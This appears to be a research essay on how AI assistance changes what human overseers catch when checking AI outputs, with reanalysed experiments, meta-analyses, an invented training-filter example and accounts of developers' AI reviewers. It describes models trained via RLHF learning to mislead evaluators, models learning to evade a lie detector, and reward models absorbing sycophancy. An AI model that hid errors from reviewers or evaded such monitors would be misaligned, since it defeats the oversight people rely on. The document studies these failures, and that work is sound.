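People's trust in an assistant also depends on how well it has worked before. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, one group received advice whose quality fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 problems. In the ten problems before the change, people's final moves were good 69.6% of the time. This fell to 20.8% in the next five problems and recovered only to 32.8% in the last five. The moves that people chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the drop came from following advice they had learned to trust earlier. Continuing to trust the advice was reasonable for the first few problems after the change, but the slow recovery means that an assistant that suddenly gets worse can lead to many bad decisions before people adjust.

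People would adjust their reliance better if they learned where an assistant fails as well as how often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people do learn this. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. People could then bid money to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success.

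The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, since a tool that fails on easy cases is hard to predict. Those failures did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than failures on hard diagrams did.

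If overseers give errors the same weight in every kind of case, their overall level of trust will be too high for some kinds and too low for others. This evidence is only indirect, because the participants were deciding whether to pay for a tool and were not asked to find mistakes in its work.

Teaching people about their own abilities does not seem to solve the problem either. In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial helped people judge how well they were doing at logical reasoning, but it did not make them noticeably more accurate when the AI's advice was wrong.

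### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of this research, combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compares results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

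A newer analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), found similar results for generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people made only small checks. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

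A perfect reasoner who knew how reliable the assistant was would never do worse on average than the better of the person and the assistant alone, so these results are good evidence that people combine their judgement with an AI's imperfectly. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54), but better than both when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46). The loss when the AI is stronger could come from following its errors or from rejecting its correct answers, and these results don't show which. In Kong's data, it came mostly from rejecting correct answers, since people gave the AI far too little weight.

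Two results that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show how little average accuracy can reveal about the cases an AI gets wrong. In one task, people identified birds in photographs. They scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 90%. The AI got 27 of every 100 questions wrong, and people working with it must have answered at least 17 of those correctly, even if they accepted every correct answer it gave. In the other task, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. They scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 69%. They could have scored 69% by catching all of the AI's errors or none of them, depending on how often they rejected its correct answers.

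Averages also make it hard to judge whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis linked them to larger gains over people working alone. Both findings are compatible with the fact-checking results, where adding an explanation to the AI's verdict helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The average effect of such an explanation depends largely on how often the AI in the experiment is right.

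Vaccaro and colleagues point out that many experiments report only overall accuracy, and that in fields such as radiology a rare error can be extremely harmful. A person might therefore be worth including even if the AI is more accurate alone, as long as they catch some of those errors. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy can't show whether people catch these errors.

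## What uneven errors do to training and safety checks

When people overseeing an AI model miss an error, they can do wider harm than a radiologist who misses one of the software's errors and harms one patient. Developers use the overseers' verdicts to train the next version of the model and to decide whether it is safe to release. If AI assistance changes which errors overseers catch, it can also change which errors the model learns to make.

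### When a missed error costs more

Average accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that missing a model's error costs *k* times as much as wrongly overturning one of its correct answers. Help then reduces the total cost only if

$$
k < \frac{P(\text{assistant right}) \times \text{gain}}{P(\text{assistant wrong}) \times \text{loss}}
$$

where the gain and the loss are the changes in people's accuracy on the two groups of cases. With the subtask-delegation figures from Shi and colleagues, the limit is

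$$
\frac{0.634 \times 11.5}{0.366 \times 14.4} \approx 1.4
$$

Delegation raised average accuracy, but it was worth using only if missing an error was less than about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly overturning an answer. For candidate answers the limit was about 0.85, so they did slightly more harm than good even if the two mistakes were equally bad. This was mainly because of one dataset, FACTS.

The limit would be much higher for a more accurate assistant. If delegation produced the same gain and loss, the limit would be about 15 for an assistant that was right 95% of the time and about 79 for one that was right 99% of the time. A developer with a very accurate assistant could therefore reasonably accept some loss on the cases the assistant gets wrong.

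But *k* can also be very large in safety work. A household robot that needlessly refuses an instruction wastes a little time, while one that carries out a dangerous instruction could injure someone. The errors are also unequal in training, where rejecting a good output usually loses the developer one example, but approving a bad one teaches the model to produce more like it.

### Flaws that survive selection

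In an invented example, a model's outputs have two kinds of flaw. The assistant detects flaw A, which appears in 10% of outputs, but misses flaw B, which appears in 1%. Unaided reviewers catch 40% of each. Aided reviewers catch 80% of A but only 20% of B, because they search less carefully where the assistant has flagged nothing. This halving of the catch rate for B is somewhat worse than the loss Shi and colleagues found with delegation.

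The developer keeps only the outputs that reviewers approve, trains the model to imitate them, and then repeats this with the new model's outputs. The table gives the flaws left after two rounds, as a percentage of the original number of outputs.

| | At the start | After unaided review | After aided review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 10% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Flaw B | 1% | 0.36% | 0.64% |
| Total | 11% | 3.96% | 1.04% |

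Aided review leaves about a quarter as many flaws in total as unaided review, but nearly twice as many cases of flaw B, which the assistant can't detect. It is still the better choice unless flaw B is more than about 11 times as harmful as flaw A. Its advantage shrinks over repeated rounds, because eventually almost all the remaining flaws are flaw B, which unaided reviewers remove faster. From the ninth round onwards, aided review leaves more flaws in total.

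A safety check by the same aided reviewers would also exaggerate the improvement. They would find flaws in 8.2% of outputs at the start and about 0.5% after two rounds, a 16-fold drop. The true rate, as a share of the outputs that remain, would fall from 11% to about 1.2%, less than a tenfold drop. Unaided reviewers would underestimate the number of flaws too, but they would get the size of the improvement right because they catch the same share of both kinds.

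This kind of comparison matters to developers. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built, so the claim is only as sound as those evaluations.

The example makes several assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- The new model reproduces the approved outputs' flaws at exactly the same rates. If both flaws come from a common cause, such as carelessness, training away flaw A might also reduce flaw B, and aided review would look better.
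- Reviewers catch the same share of each flaw every round. In practice, the instances of flaw A that survive the first round are probably harder to spot than average, so flaw A would fall more slowly than the table suggests.
- Reviewers never reject a sound output. If aided reviewers rejected more than 20% of sound outputs, flaw B would become more common relative to sound ones.
- The model does not learn to get flaws past the reviewers. If it does, flaw B could become more common even though reviewers catch some of it.

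Most developers also train models in ways other than filtering outputs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the main model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model can learn any regular pattern in the raters' mistakes. Shah and colleagues give the example of reward models that favour longer answers even when those answers are no better. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, warn that reward models trained on millions of human judgements can pick up biases such as sycophancy. Their method turns a reward model into a readable list of criteria, which might help developers notice such biases.

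### Training a model on fallible approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained small models, now very old, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and no AI assistance.

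| | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

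The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved their outputs more often because the errors had moved to places where people didn't look. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the change. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

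The experiment has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that about 87% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. The model being trained therefore usually had no way to learn to answer correctly.

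Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, better prompts and full stories, and accuracy rose to more than 70%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as it had in their rerun of the original set-up. They did not repeat the tests with people, so they can't say whether the model's wrong answers had become more convincing. They also looked at the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not rerun that training with the full descriptions.

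Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text, and that cutting inputs short is common. That is a fair description of some rating work, but withholding the story makes the experiment poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The experiment is more useful for showing what can happen when approval carries little information about whether an answer is right. Approval from aided reviewers is similarly uninformative about flaws that their assistant misses. The rerun suggests a remedy, because accuracy improved greatly once the model and its judge could both see the evidence.

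*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. Training of this kind increased the share of a model's responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also made the model's language more misleading. On political questions, for example, vague wording rose by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%.

Another experiment, reported in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), added a lie detector to the training process, which is closer to the situation in the invented example. The trained model could become honest or learn to evade the detector. The detector caught about 35% of lies when it was set to allow no false alarms, and 99.8% when it could wrongly flag a quarter of honest answers. Unusual wording could still fool it. A developer who tunes such a tool to avoid false alarms leaves more undetected lies for training to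 reward.

### How developers use AI help

OpenAI's code review is the best-documented case of a developer using AI to help its staff check AI work. An AI reviewer examines every change that staff propose to the company's code, much of which AI writes, and comments on possible bugs. The 2026 paper on comprehension audits found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight in production, but OpenAI's system is arguably one, and its developers consider it one.

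Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that the reviewer should make a comment only when its expected value is positive:

$$
P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}
$$

The first term is the expected saving from catching a real problem. The other two are the cost of a person checking the comment and the expected damage from a false alarm. The company accepts that the reviewer will miss some bugs it could have caught, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For automated checks during training, it instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible.

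This is sensible, but the formula treats each comment separately. It has no term for how a lack of comments affects the person reading the review, who may take it as a sign that the code is safe. If that makes people check less, leaving out a doubtful comment does more harm than the formula accounts for.

The company's staff know about this danger. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", and Trębacz said in a talk that people were already starting to rely on the reviewer. She also described the opposite problem. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right.

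OpenAI has some encouraging evidence. Fewer code changes now need bug fixes afterward, and programmers change their code in response to about 53% of the AI reviewer's comments. As with the Swedish screening trial, though, the total could improve even if people caught fewer of the errors that the AI misses. The count of bug fixes also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, and OpenAI did not compare people who had the reviewer with people who didn't.

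The same underlying model writes and reviews much of this code, so OpenAI also checks whether the reviewer overlooks the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. Developers acted on 46% of its comments on code written entirely by AI, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to be reassuring. But a bug that both the writer and the reviewer overlook produces no comment, so it can't affect either rate. Another OpenAI test, which varied the reviewer's computing time, used only problems that people had already confirmed.

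AI makes some oversight decisions without a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent, instead of the user, decides whether a coding agent may act outside its restricted environment. Because no person takes part in that step, no one can over-rely on the AI or correct its decision.

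AI also helps in less direct ways. For a dataset called CoVal, OpenAI asked members of the public for criteria for judging AI responses, then used a language model and human reviewers to condense them into a shorter list. OpenAI also kept the full list, which is useful because a criterion that only one person thought of might be the only one that catches a rare flaw. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring of models during training and includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as its main methods.

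It is much harder to find out how companies help the people who rate outputs for training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collecting these ratings is one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all of the model's human preference data and explained how it was collected. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether raters saw an AI's verdict before giving their own. Many new projects avoid the expense of human ratings by using AI feedback instead.

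### Would unaided people do any better?

Supporters of AI assistance can reply that unaided people are the wrong comparison. AI outputs are getting longer and more complicated, and Shi and colleagues describe people as quickly becoming the weak link in oversight. Nobody can carefully read a contract of several thousand pages every few minutes. If unaided reviewers in the invented example caught only 15% of each flaw, aided reviewers would do better on both, even with their 20% catch rate on flaw B.

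This is a good reply for tasks that people can hardly do alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, unaided people were right on only about a fifth of the questions the model got wrong, and suggested answers caused no measurable loss. But longer outputs will probably make aided reviewers worse too. If the assistant misses a flaw in a long contract, the reviewer still has to search the whole contract to find it, and has less reason to look.

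Help could still make people more likely to find that flaw by saving them time elsewhere, as the risk scores seem to have done for the social workers in Colorado. So whether an assistant's help improves people's work on the cases it misses depends largely on how they use the time it saves.

The answer could also change as people gain experience. Jain and colleagues found that their assistance stopped helping once raters had practised, and they suggest building assistants that teach raters to do the task better. Such an assistant might improve raters' judgement even on cases where it can't give useful advice.

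A developer with the budget for two reviews of each output could use one aided reviewer and one unaided reviewer. In the invented example, two aided reviews in each round would leave 0.43% of outputs flawed after two rounds, two unaided reviews would leave 1.43%, and one of each would leave 0.37%. This assumes that the two reviewers miss flaws independently, which is unlikely, but the unaided reviewer would at least not share mistakes that came from the assistant.

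Some safety work can avoid human verdicts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, and measured success with public benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks could score the results, which avoided relying on a person who might miss mistakes. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks that have no such benchmark.

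### What a test of assistance should report

A test of whether help weakens oversight needs to report people's accuracy separately for cases the assistant got right and cases it got wrong. Cases should be sorted by the answer people saw on their screens, which was not always the answer Shi and colleagues used.

The test also needs an unaided group that judges the same material, with people assigned to the groups at random. Worledge and colleagues had such a group in their study of debt claims. They measured over-reliance by counting the cases in which an aided reviewer followed a wrong recommendation and an unaided reviewer got the answer right.

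That count would be above zero even if the assistant had no effect, because two people often disagree. If two reviewers are each independently right 60% of the time, the first will be wrong and the second right in 24% of cases. A fair measure would subtract the cases in which the aided reviewer rejected the wrong recommendation and the unaided one made the mistake.

Planting errors would greatly reduce the number of outputs people have to judge in such tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in people's catch rate from 40% to 20%, researchers would need about 80 independent judgements in each group of cases where the assistant is wrong. If the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, each group would have to judge about 8,000 randomly chosen outputs to reach that number. Researchers can also plant errors that they know the assistant misses.

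Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance did not test it on subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and colleagues did. But errors researchers invent may differ from those training produces. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On programs from their own trained model, it did little better than chance. A good test would therefore also include real mistakes, which experts could find by checking a random sample of approved outputs without time limits.

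Developers would need to repeat the test as they train new versions of the model. In the invented example, flaw B makes up 9% of flaws at the start and 62% after two rounds of aided review, so reviewers who did well on the first model's errors could do badly on the third model's.
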